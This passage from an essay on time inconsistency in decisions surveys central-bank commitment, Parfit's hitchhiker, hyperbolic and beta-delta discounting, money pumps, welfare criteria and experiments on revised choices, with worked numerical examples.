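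People can believe a less ambitious promise. If the bank promises inflation of *r* and breaks the promise, it gains (2 − *r*)²/2 now and loses (4 − *r*²)/2 a year later. If it weights next year 0.9 as much as this year, it will keep any promise between about 0.1 and 2 per cent. If it weights next year only half as much, the lowest promise it will keep is about 0.7 per cent. Longer periods of distrust can make lower promises credible, and Stokey notes that reputation can sustain the good outcome if everyone is patient enough. A bank with a reputation to lose has the same values as before, but it keeps its word because its incentives have changed.

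Without a law or a reputation at stake, it is less clear why the bank should keep its promise, since by December the promise has already had its effect. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, also question why the first date should determine policy at all later dates. In their example, the plan that is best from the first date allows some inflation at the start and less and less afterwards. A bank that planned again ten years later would want to restart the same pattern from there. They quote the economist Lars Svensson, who asked what is special about "date zero".

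Their own proposal is to look for policies that remain acceptable at every date. This rules out, for example, any policy with an alternative that is better when judged from every present and future date. Under the remaining policies, old promises carry some weight, but less as time passes. So even a planner whose values never change could reasonably ask how much weight it should give to the date at which it happened to make its plan.

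### The hitchhiker

A person can face the same problem when only one other person's expectations matter. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and he promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he can pay. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. He knows this and she can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

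Decision theorists often use a harsher version, given in AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, in which the stranded man is about to die of thirst. The driver is as selfish as he is and very good at reading faces. His ranking is

rescued without paying > rescued and pays > left in the desert

He has this ranking both in the desert and in town. In the desert, the driver's skill rules out the first possibility, so he would gladly commit to paying. In town, nothing he does can put him back in the desert, so only the first two possibilities remain, and he prefers to keep his money.

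Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* puts the price at $1,000 and points out that the driver needn't be a perfect judge. If the man values his life at $1 million, being someone who pays is worthwhile if it raises his chance of rescue by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. (Arbital also compares the case to the transparent Newcomb problem, where someone can see what a predictor has given him before he chooses.)

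The example depends on the man being selfish. If he cared enough about keeping his word, he would prefer being rescued and paying to being rescued without paying. He would have this preference both in the desert and after the rescue, so his two selves would not conflict.

Suppose the selfish hitchhiker could sign an enforceable contract in the desert. In town he would rather not pay, but he wouldn't wish that he had been unable to sign, because then he would be dead. The nobleman at 60 does wish that his younger self had been unable to sign the document. Binding the hitchhiker's later self is therefore much easier to justify than binding the nobleman's. The contract only takes away the hitchhiker's chance to keep $1,000, and he would never have reached town if the driver had foreseen that he would have that chance.

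Still, his later self gains by breaking an unenforceable promise. He understands the facts, and his ideals haven't changed. He has always ranked being rescued and keeping the money as the best outcome.

### Should he simply pay?

Parfit argues that the man in the desert can't just decide to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He would first have to become trustworthy, so that he sometimes acted against his own interests. Parfit accepts that it would be rational for the man to make this change if he could, but it doesn't follow that paying would then be rational.

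Gauthier thinks it would be, just as he thinks it rational to drink the toxin. He defends this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), and Macintosh (2022) lists the principles behind it. On this view, an act can be rational because it results from the way of deliberating that makes the agent's life go best, even if another act would have been better for the agent at that moment.

*How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) gives Gauthier's condition for making a commitment and keeping it. The agent must expect that keeping it will make her life go better than if she had made no commitment. The hitchhiker meets this condition, since paying $1,000 and being alive is better than being left in the desert. If we extend the condition to the bank, the bank meets it too, since its loss is 0 if it keeps a promise of zero inflation and 2 if it makes no promise. On this view, which McClennen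 shares, the hitchhiker doesn't need a contract.

Gauthier's condition doesn't require people to keep every commitment that was sensible to make. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes two men on a desert island who can see each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. But in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to acquire, the second man should keep the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. Under the condition Mintoff gives, the man should hand over the coconut, because ignoring the threat would leave him worse off than if he had never resolved to ignore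 threats.

Critics reply that an intention doesn't bind the person who has it. Once in town, the hitchhiker has already received everything his intention to pay could get him, and he is free to change his mind. Even if the intention were a promise to himself, he could release himself from it.

Parfit supports a similar point with the case of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats and torture can no longer influence him. Taking the drug was rational, and reversing its effects while the robber is still there would be irrational. But the man acts irrationally when he begs the robber to kill the children he loves. So a disposition can be worth having even if it leads to irrational acts.

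A defender of Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating, while a hitchhiker who pays knows what he is doing and why. This weakens the comparison, but Gauthier still has to explain why the man in town should compare paying with never having made a commitment, since he can no longer undo the one he made. He should keep the money if he should consider only what he can still affect, but he should pay if he should judge his way of deliberating by how his whole life goes, because people who deliberate as Gauthier recommends get out of the desert. Both sides can agree that those people do better, but they disagree about whether this gives the man in town a reason to hand over $1,000.

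Bratman's appeal to later regret is unlikely to help in the hitchhiker's case. People who break a resolution to resist temptation often regret it afterwards, but a selfish man who is safe at home with his money has little to regret.

### Sharing a goal without trust

The hitchhiker's later self gains by breaking the plan, but a person's successive selves can also fail to cooperate when none of them gains from the failure. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night. He would achieve more if he rested, but he doesn't believe his later selves will work hard even if he goes to bed early for them.

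The writer models such cases as a game between successive selves who all want the same total reward, with later rewards discounted at a constant rate. Each self knows what the earlier selves did and chooses what seems best given what it expects the later ones to do. The model leaves out the steep discounting that can reverse a person's preferences.

We can use invented numbers to see how this goes wrong for Dean. An early night followed by a good day's work is worth 2, a late night is worth 1, and giving up is worth 0. Each day's Dean believes the later ones will keep staying up late as long as nobody breaks the streak, and will give up for good if anyone does. If each day counts for 0.9 as much as the day before, staying up totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while going to bed early gives 2 and then nothing. So he stays up, and so do all the Deans after him. Their prediction that the late nights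 will continue is correct, but if they had all gone to bed early, the total would have been 20.

Dean fits the definition of time inconsistency only loosely, because the one thing his selves disagree about is whether they can rely on one another. He would gladly commit himself to early nights for good, and his later selves would be glad too. But he wouldn't commit himself to a single early night on Wednesday, because he expects Thursday's Dean to give up.

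The writer acknowledges a weakness in this kind of example. If Dean went to bed early one night, the next day's Dean might see no point in giving up, since he could still do some useful work. A common refinement in game theory excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out when the time came. The writer answers that people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them, and suggests that a person's view of herself may determine which threats against herself are credible.

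A shared identity might also solve the problem. If all of Dean's selves saw him as someone who rests and then works, they could rely on that without working out what the others believe. The writer offers this only as a conjecture, but it fits Dean's case well, because he would go to bed early as soon as he trusted his later selves to work. Trust alone wouldn't solve the central bank's problem, because once people believe its promise of zero inflation, the bank gains by breaking it.

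## Smaller sooner or larger later: steep discounting of the future

Dean discounts later rewards at a constant rate, so he never changes his mind about a reward just because it has come closer. Many people, however, seem to prefer the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller, sooner one when it is within reach.

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight the longer one has to wait for it. An exponential discounter takes off the same proportion of the remaining value for each extra week. If *δ* is the fraction of value left after a week's delay, a reward of size *A* that is *D* weeks away is worth *Aδ*ᴰ now. A hyperbolic discounter values it at *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means steeper discounting. For this discounter, the first week of waiting takes off a bigger share of the remaining value than the eleventh.

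Suppose *k* is 2 per week, and someone can have either $100 or, a week after that, $200. Her valuations change like this as the first payment approaches:

| Weeks until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 28.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the $200 until half a week before the first payment, and the $100 from then on. As Cheung (2024) points out, she can switch without any change in her information or circumstances. An exponential discounter would never switch, because for him the $200 is always worth 2*δ* times as much as the $100.

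A *k* of 2 is extreme and was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, but constant discount rates have trouble describing even ordinary impatience. Laibson (2018) calculates in *Intertemporal Choice Theory* that someone who discounts tomorrow by 1 per cent, and every later day at the same rate, would value 100 units of utility a year away at only 2.6 units now. If he discounts by a more believable 5 per cent a year, he will value tomorrow almost as much as today.

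An older explanation of the switch is that a cue, such as the sight of dessert, sets off a sudden craving. The psychiatrist George Ainslie objects, in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003), that people learn what follows such cues. If dessert always becomes irresistible at the table, a diner should come to expect this and rank dessert higher even before sitting down. Hyperbolic discounting explains the switch even when the diner expects the temptation. Ainslie also reports that hyperbolic curves have repeatedly fitted the spontaneous choices of animals and people better than exponential ones, though this doesn't settle what such experiments measure.

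### Strotz's consumer and the beta-delta model

Strotz described his consumer with a formula that makes the role of the present date explicit. At date *τ*, the consumer ranks plans of spending by

*Φ*(*τ*) = ∫ *λ*(*t* − *τ*) *u*(*C*(*t*), *t*) d*t*

Here *u* is the satisfaction he gets at date *t* from spending *C*(*t*), and *λ* is the weight he gives it, which depends on how far off that date is. As time passes, *τ* moves forward and the whole curve of weights moves with it. Dates that once lay on the flat, distant part of the curve end up on the steep part near the present.

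Strotz saw signs of this in everyday life. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the security of army life but not just yet. Car dealers advertised instalment plans with no payments for the first two months. He supposed that most people are born with curves of this kind and that parents and society teach them to plan consistently. This training changes some people's tastes, so they no longer want to bind themselves. Others only learn to behave consistently, and still binge occasionally and commit themselves when they can.

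Behavioural economists mostly use a simpler curve with a single drop after the present:

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

The factor *β*, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of all future costs and benefits, and *δ* discounts them further at a constant rate. Laibson illustrates this with *β* = ½ and *δ* = 1. Exercise takes 6 units of immediate effort and brings 8 units of benefit later. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so the person doesn't do it. Exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so she plans to, but tomorrow she will make the same calculation as today. A naive person joins a gym and never goes, while a sophisticated one doesn't join.

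Sophistication helps more in another of his examples. A project takes (3/2)ᵗ units of effort if someone does it on day *t*, so the effort grows by half each day. A naive person gives tomorrow's effort half weight, so she always prefers to wait until tomorrow. If the deadline is day 10, she does the project then, with about 58 units of effort. A sophisticated person also waits on day 1, when the project would take 1.5 units. But on day 2 she foresees that if she waits again, she won't do it until day 4. At half weight, the effort on day 4 would count as about 2.5 units, so she does the project on day 2, when it takes 2.25.

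### The same formula at every date

A hyperbolic discounter's earlier and later selves disagree because they rank the same dated payments in opposite orders, as in Schwarz's example of the $100 and the $105. They disagree even though she has valued rewards at *A*/(1 + *kD*) all along, which is why she can say that nothing about her has changed.

Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who care about one another to different degrees. Each year the eldest surviving brother divides the income from an estate, and one brother dies, eldest first. They could all follow the same rule, such as "I get twice as much as each of the others". The eldest would then want the second and third brothers to receive equal shares, but the second brother, once in charge, would take twice the third brother's share. They disagree despite sharing a rule because "I" refers to a different brother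 each time, just as "now" refers to a different date each time for the discounter.

So the changing-values reading fits her, but she hasn't gone through anything like the nobleman's loss of his ideals. The later disagreement already follows from how she values things today.

In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) show that discounting of this kind can arise when a person cares about her overall well-being at later dates, which itself depends on what will happen after those dates. It need not come from weakness or from caring too little about the future. Suppose that in each of three weeks she gives full weight to that week's pleasure, half weight to her well-being the next week and a quarter to her well-being the week after. In week 1, the pleasures of week 2 get a weight of ½. Those of week 3 also get ½: ¼ directly and ¼ through her well-being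 in week 2. So in week 1 she gives weeks 2 and 3 equal weight, but in week 2 she gives week 3 only half the weight of the present. These are the beta-delta weights with *β* = ½ and *δ* = 1.

Galperti and Strulovici prove that a person must be time-inconsistent if her preferences have the same form at every date and she cares directly about her well-being beyond the next period. By week 2 her choice can no longer benefit her week-1 self. In this she may resemble the central bank, but the bank in December still ranks whole histories as it did in January, while she now ranks them only by her well-being from week 2 onwards.

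### Discounting because the reward may disappear

People may also discount a reward because they might never get it. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a debtor defaulting and another animal raiding a food store. If the risk of losing the reward is a known, constant rate *λ* per week, the chance that it survives *t* weeks is e^(−*λt*), so someone who doesn't mind the wait itself should discount exponentially.

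The biologist Peter Sozou asked what she should do if she knows that the risk is constant but not how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, has her average over the possible rates. Suppose her probabilities for *λ* follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, so that low rates are likelier than high ones. The chance of survival is then

∫₀^∞ (1/*k*) e^(−*λ*/*k*) e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = (1/*k*)/(1/*k* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*)

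The hyperbolic discount curve flattens at long delays because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low risk of disappearing, so waiting another week adds little to that risk.

She also learns as she waits. If the reward is still there after *s* weeks, Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of (1 + *ks*)/(1 + *kt*) of lasting until week *t*. Now let the same risk threaten two rewards, *A* in week *a* and *B* in week *b*. When she compares them, the factor (1 + *ks*) cancels out:

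value of *A* / value of *B* = *A*(1 + *kb*) / *B*(1 + *ka*)

This ratio does not depend on *s*, so she never reverses her preference. With *k* = 2, she starts by valuing the two payments at 4.8 and 8.7, as the impatient person does. But after ten safe weeks, her estimate of the risk has fallen from 2 per week to about 0.1. The $200 is now worth 200 × 21/23, or about 183, so she waits for it. On the first day, she would have chosen $100 at once over $200 in a week, because she had no evidence yet that the money was safe.

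Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, therefore distinguish two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". One concerns different choices with shorter and longer delays, and the other concerns the same choice at different times. They say Sozou's account predicts the opposite of a reversal, because a person who learns that the risk is low should become more patient. But someone who updates correctly has allowed for this from the start, so her preference does not change in strength.

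If she took the $100 in week 10 while claiming to care only about the risk, she would be ignoring ten weeks of evidence. Reminding her of that evidence should change her mind, but it would not sway the impatient person, who has no doubt that the $200 will arrive.

### When choices reverse but values don't

Dasgupta and Maskin's own account, in which choices do reverse, concerns uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or by a blackberry bush, which has richer fruit but will probably ripen later. Either bush may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit at any time.

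Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 calories and due on day 5, and the blackberries are worth 125 and due on day 10. Each bush has an 8 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its due day, and crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives the raspberries a value of about 68 calories at the start and the blackberries 72, so the bird goes to the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day 5, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 91, so the bird switches to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' early value came from the chance that they would ripen soon, and that chance shrinks as the days pass.

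The bird has reversed its choice, but it isn't time-inconsistent. It gains by switching and would have no reason to prevent itself from doing so. Its first choice was a conditional plan, like deciding to take an umbrella if it rains.

Inconsistency arises in unusual situations. The bird can't observe the odds of early ripening, so Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that it has evolved an urge to switch that works well on average. In some laboratory experiments, pigeons chose between a smaller, sooner amount of food and a larger, later one, and neither ever arrived early. Many chose the larger amount and then switched. With experience, some of these pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented them from switching.

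Dasgupta and Maskin can call the urge a mistake because they measure success by survival and reproduction, a standard that stays the same throughout. This standard doesn't transfer easily to people. Someone who wants the $100 now may have an urge that evolved for other circumstances, but she may not care about having as many descendants as possible, so it doesn't follow that she has misjudged what she cares about.

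Gabaix and Laibson consider a person who is perfectly patient but bad at imagining the future. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2022), she has to estimate how good an experience will be, and her estimates get noisier the further off it is. So she sensibly moves each estimate towards the average for experiences of that kind. If that average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, her estimate of an experience that will really be worth *u* in *t* weeks is, on average,

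*u*/(1 + *αt*)

where *α* is the variance of the noise per week divided by the variance in how good such experiences really are. With *α* = 2 and two experiences worth 100 and 200, her average estimates match the table for the $100 and the $200. Her choices do tend to reverse, because when the smaller reward arrives she sees it clearly, while the larger one is still a week away and blurred.

Even so, she doesn't want to commit herself, since she expects to know more later. An observer who knew what both experiences were worth could predict how her estimates would move. She can't, because if she expected to raise an estimate, she would raise it now. Her reversals therefore don't count as time inconsistency. If she takes the smaller reward, she makes a mistake by her own standards that better information would correct.

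Gabaix and Laibson mention some evidence that fits this account. Monkeys facing an abstract choice on a computer screen acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second, but showed little discounting when the same delays appeared in a foraging task. In another study, teaching older workers about the benefits of delaying their Social Security pensions reduced early retirement one year later by four percentage points. Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to exist alongside ordinary impatience and present bias.

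Checking whether people try to bind themselves may not settle the matter. Only someone in conflict with her later self would want to bind herself, but Laibson gives several reasons why people with such a conflict might rarely do so: commitments cost money, circumstances may change, and many people are at least partly naive about what they will do.

### The money pump

If the discounter's preferences reverse, a trader can take advantage of her. Suppose she is due to receive $100 in ten weeks. The trader offers to swap it for $200 in eleven weeks, for a fee of $1 today. She values the swap at 8.7 − 4.8 = 3.9, so she accepts. In week 10, he offers her $70 immediately for the $200. She now values the $200 at 66.7, so she accepts again. She has paid $1 to end up with $70 instead of $100.

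Such losses grow with the strength of the reversal. According to Drazen Prelec's *Decreasing Impatience* (2004), people whose impatience falls more sharply with delay more often make choices in two-stage problems that leave them with something worse than they could have had.

One reply is that a different agent makes each trade. A trader could profit in the same way from two people, one patient and the other impatient, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational. This reply again uses Hanson's comparison between selves and persons. Hedden would add that the discounter never chooses the two trades as a pair.

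The reply may be too broad. Someone whose preferences among pies are circular could also use it, since a trader needs time to exploit her too. But she holds all those preferences at once, so they conflict before anyone trades with her, while the discounter's ranking is consistent at any one moment.

A better reply is that the discounter can foresee the switch. She can calculate from her own formula that in week 10 she will sell the $200 for anything above $66.70. If she takes this into account, she will see that the first swap amounts to paying $1 to exchange $100 for $70, and she will refuse it. So the money pump works only on a naive discounter, who wrongly predicts her own choices. It doesn't show that there is anything wrong with discounting hyperbolically.

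Even with foresight, the sophisticated discounter still doesn't get the $200. Today she would pay up to $3.90 for a contract that made the swap final. Without one, she keeps her $100. She regards this as a loss now, but in week 10 she will be glad to have the money.

### Whose ranking should count

An economist has to decide which ranking to use when judging whether such a contract makes her better off. Strotz suggested trusting people's decisions about the future as long as none of the dates involved is close. He thought Mr Smith was probably as good a judge as anyone of how much Mr Smith in 1960 mattered relative to Mr Smith in 1970, and would let him commit himself if the commitment began a couple of years later. He was more worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but have bad consequences later.

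In the beta-delta model, the corresponding standard is the long-run criterion, which sets *β* to 1. Exercise is then worth −6 + 8 = 2 on any day, so the person is better off exercising. One argument for this criterion is that someone planning for a distant week isn't yet drawn to either reward. But distance can also make people underrate what they will enjoy. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that an impulsive choice can lead to one of the high points of someone's life, although she would have decided against it beforehand and may regret it later. He asks why her views before or after should count for more than her choice at the time.

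Galperti and Strulovici give another reason to take the present self seriously. If beta-delta weights come from caring about one's well-being at every later date, *β* isn't simply a bias to remove. They suggest that choices made with these weights may be a more reasonable guide to welfare than those of an exponential discounter, who cares directly only about her well-being in the next period.

A more cautious criterion counts one outcome as better only if all the selves agree. It can't settle the choice between the $100 and the $200, because the self in week 10 disagrees with the earlier ones. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, complain that welfare judgements are often ambiguous in this way if every decision point has its own agent. (They prefer a model in which the person cares about which options she has, as well as what she chooses, and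 her selves all agree.) But the criterion can still rule out some serious mistakes. The naive person who does her project on day 10 at a cost of 58 could have done it on day 1 for 1.5. On day 1 she would have preferred that, since even at half weight the later cost is 29, and on day 10 she would be glad to have finished already.

A majority vote among the selves is less cautious. In the ten weeks before the first payment, nearly all of them would rather wait for the $200. But if she had heard about the offer only three days before the first payment, every self would have preferred the $100, and it is hard to see why her welfare should depend on when she heard. Mitrouchev and Buonomo add that a majority may be badly informed and that selves need not count equally. They find it just as arbitrary to let the present self or the first self decide, or to give most weight to a self that seems especially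 rational.

Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that economists must first settle what makes someone the same person over time. If the earlier and later selves are different individuals, the long-run criterion lets one person's preferences override another's, and applying it requires a way to compare their interests. Requiring the selves to agree already treats them a little like separate people, since each has a veto. If they are one person because of, say, a psychological connection, then features of that person's psychology may be a good basis for deciding which preferences count. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo find no consensus on what the connection is.

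A theory of identity may help more with the nobleman than with the discounter. Over 35 years, his character may change so much that his wife can reasonably wonder whether he is still the man she made her promise to. The discounter changes her mind in half a week, so on almost any theory she is the same person throughout, and we still don't know whether she is better off with $100 now or $200 next week.

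## What experiments on revised choices can show

A hyperbolic discounter and a patient person with poor foresight may both plan to wait for a larger reward and then take the smaller one. To study such reversals, researchers ask people to choose in advance and then again from the same options when the time comes. Strack and Taubinsky call this a revision design in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (2021). Experimenters usually tell people that either choice may be the one that counts, so they have a reason to take both seriously.

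### An apple or a Mars bar

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) describe a well-known experiment in which they offered 200 people at work in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week. Participants could choose a healthy snack (apples or bananas) or an unhealthy one (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts). A week later, the researchers asked everyone to choose again. They pretended to have lost the list of first choices, according to Krügel and Uhl (2023) in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*. About half the participants had chosen fruit in advance, but only about a fifth chose it on the day.

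The experiment also varied hunger. People made their first choice either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the snack was due at one of the same two times, which gave four groups of 50. Hungry people chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. Two of the groups made both choices at the same time of day. Read and van Leeuwen had predicted that even these groups would move towards unhealthy snacks on the day, and they report that their main predictions were strongly confirmed. A change in hunger is therefore unlikely to fully explain the shift.

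They explain the switch from fruit to chocolate by the extra weight people put on immediate pleasure. Suppose fruit brings 25 units of benefit straight away and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 straight away and 100 later. Someone who gives half weight to everything after the present values the fruit at 125 on the day and the chocolate at 150. A week earlier, all the benefits are in the future and get half weight, so the same person values the fruit at 112.5 and the chocolate at 100. On this account, the person ranks the same outcomes differently at the two times, so the changing-values reading is correct.

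### What people may have learned in the meantime

A person can also switch because she has learned something during the week. Suppose that on one day in ten she will have overeaten, and will prefer an apple to a chocolate bar by 10 units. On the other nine she will prefer the chocolate by 1. A week ahead, she doesn't know which kind of day it will be. The apple's average advantage is

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1

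so she chooses the apple. If many people like her do the same, nine in ten of them will switch to chocolate, and nobody will switch the other way.

Her values stay the same. She always ranks the apple first for days when she has overeaten and the chocolate first for other days, and if she had known in advance that it would be an ordinary day, she would have ordered chocolate. She also doesn't want to bind herself, because compared with always getting chocolate, a binding order for an apple is worth 0.1 on average, while being free to choose on the day is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

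Strack and Taubinsky show that a similar story can reproduce the results of the snack experiment. In their version, fruit is better than the unhealthy snack by 5 with probability 0.2, and otherwise worse by 1. They suppose that 38 per cent of people don't yet know which kind of day it will be, and the rest do. Out of 200 people, the 76 who don't know all choose fruit in advance, as do about 25 of the 124 who know, so about half the group chooses fruit. On the day, only 40 people, a fifth, want fruit. About 61 have switched to an unhealthy snack and none have switched to fruit.

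This works because a choice shows which option someone prefers, but not by how much. If the woman in the first example overate on only one day in a hundred, she would still order the apple as long as its advantage on that day was more than 99 times its disadvantage on each of the other days. Her choices can't rule out an advantage that large, though it may be hard to believe.

Strack and Taubinsky prove a result about people who know how likely each state of affairs is and choose whatever is best on average. They assume that a person's preferences on the day are single-peaked, meaning she has a favourite point on some scale and likes options less the further they are from it. Preferences between only two options are always single-peaked. If the experimenter also knows how she ranks all the options in advance, her choices are incompatible with time consistency only if she ranks some pair of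 options one way in advance and the opposite way every time the day comes. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment that has found this.

Other kinds of preference can fail the test less obviously. Suppose there are six foods with no natural order, numbered 1 to 6. In advance, she would rather have one picked at random from 2, 4 and 6 than from 1, 3 and 5. If on the day she would prefer the reverse, whatever happened in between, she is inconsistent, even if no pair of foods always reverses in her ranking.

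Some evidence suggests that passing circumstances matter a good deal. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger observed people's food choices on two occasions and found that their tendency to switch to unhealthier food had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 between the two. From these correlations, Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in switching.

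Still, they doubt it is a coincidence that people in most of these experiments switch towards immediate pleasure. Learning could explain all of these switches only if people facing many different choices had rare but strong reasons to prefer the more virtuous option. The theorem allows this, but present bias is a simpler explanation for at least some of the switches.

### Dividing up work

Experiments on effort use a wider range of options. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's 2015 study, people divided work between an earlier and a later date, and could revise the division on the earlier date. They planned to do roughly half the work on the earlier date, but when that date arrived they chose to do about 45 per cent.

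Researchers use such figures to estimate *β*, the factor that multiplies all future costs and benefits in the beta-delta model. A value below 1 means that someone favours the present, and a value above 1 means that she favours the future. Strack and Taubinsky show how much the estimate depends on what people learn between the two choices. They take a case in which the average share of work falls from 50 to 45 per cent and assume that doing *x* units of work costs *x*² or *x*³, multiplied by a factor that varies with how busy the person is. All the estimates below fit the same choices exactly:

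| Assumption about how costly work is on the two dates | *β* if cost rises as *x*² | *β* if cost rises as *x*³ |
|---|---|---|
| The costs are independent, and she learns both on the earlier date | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The later cost is the earlier one times a random factor, and she learns both | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| She learns only the earlier cost, and a high one predicts an even higher one later | 1.53 | 8.17 |
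| She learns only the earlier cost, and a high one predicts a less extreme one later | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The second row shows how people could put off work without favouring the present. If the random factor is occasionally very large, it makes later work harder on average. People plan for this average, but on a typical day the later work turns out to be easier than average, so they postpone some of it.

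Strack and Taubinsky find that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's data are compatible with any *β* from 0.66 to 1.12, even after excluding the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates. A 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer suggests that selective reporting is only a modest problem in effort experiments of this kind. But combining studies doesn't remove a bias they share, and the usual estimation method relies on the assumption in the first row.

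Halevy has a different worry about the effort study. Participants made their advance choices in a laboratory and their later ones online, and the two choices weren't equally likely to count. When a replication made them equally likely to count, advance and later choices differed significantly only at high interest rates. The original study found inconsistency about effort but not about money. Halevy thinks the design may be responsible, while Strack and Taubinsky suggest that people's need for money may vary less from day to day than the burden of working.

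### Asking for a price

An experimenter can learn more by asking how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose each unit in the apple example is worth a dollar to the woman, payable much later. On one day in ten she would give up $10 for the apple, and on the other nine she would give up $1 for the chocolate. Averaged over the ten days, she would give up 10 cents for the apple. If she is consistent and predicts her tastes correctly, she will offer the same amount in advance. If she offers $1 in advance, learning can't explain the extra 90 cents.

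Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 experiment on unpleasant work uses this idea. They asked how much work people would do for various amounts of money, paid later. When people choose in advance, the work and the pay are both in the future, so present bias affects them equally. On the day, only the pay is in the future, so a present-biased person demands more of it. If people asked for an average of $9 in advance and $10 on the day, *β* would be 0.9, however much the difficulty of the work varied.

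The method needs several assumptions:

- the value of money to someone doesn't depend on which snack she eats or how much she works;
- nothing she learns between the two choices changes how much she expects to value the money;
- the experimenter knows how its value to her grows with the amount.

Strack and Taubinsky find these plausible in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, where the sums were small. The measure could also be something other than money, such as work a year from now that people can trade for work this week. Little that they learn this week is likely to change how they feel about the later work.

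Even under these assumptions, inconsistent choices don't prove that someone's values have changed. A person who underestimates how tiring the work will be also asks for too little pay when she chooses in advance. Strack and Taubinsky don't count her as consistent because their definition requires correct expectations. It also excludes some people who find resisting temptation unpleasant in itself. To apply the same-evidence test, the experimenter would have to find out what people expected the work to be like, as well as what pay they would accept.

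### Halevy's students

In many experiments, researchers ask people only once how they would choose between payments at different dates. To conclude that these people are inconsistent, a researcher has to assume that they will value delays the same way later, a property Halevy calls time invariance.

Halevy tested this assumption with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He gave them a series of choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, to find out how much they needed for waiting. The experiment measured three amounts:

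- *x*: today, for waiting from today until next week;
- *y*: today, for waiting from week 4 until week 5;
- *z*: in week 4, for waiting from week 4 until week 5.

A stationary student has *x* = *y*, a time-invariant one has *x* = *z*, and a time-consistent one has *y* = *z*. Any two of these equations imply the third.

A coin toss decided whether a student's payment for weeks 4 and 5 depended on her earlier or later choice. Students might have repeated their earlier answers to avoid the risk this created, so in a second experiment Halevy didn't tell them that they would choose again, and only the later choice counted. (The second experiment also used weeks 5 and 6.) The results were similar:

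| Properties satisfied | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Only time invariance | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 21% | 20% |
| Only time consistency | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In total, 48 per cent of the students in the first experiment and 42 per cent in the second were time-consistent. If we ignore differences of $1, which might only reflect indifference, the figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent.

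A survey on the first day alone would have misclassified many of the students, because it would have counted those who satisfied only stationarity as consistent and those who satisfied only consistency as inconsistent. Only three students in the first experiment were present-biased in the way the usual models assume. They wanted more for a delay that started immediately than for one that started in the future, and they gave the same answer four weeks later.

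Halevy suggests that some of the consistent but non-stationary students didn't trust the experimenter at first. This resembles Sozou's account, in which people discount a reward because they might not get it. Other students may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term.

A shortage of cash may explain many of the reversals. In the first experiment, 37 students became less willing, between their first and second choices, to wait for the same payment. Eighteen of them were among the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one series. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money in week 4 counts as inconsistent under Halevy's definition, because her ranking of dated payments has changed. But she may have intended all along to wait only if she could afford to, in which case she would have had no reason to bind herself. The share of students in conflict with their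 later selves could therefore be well below half.

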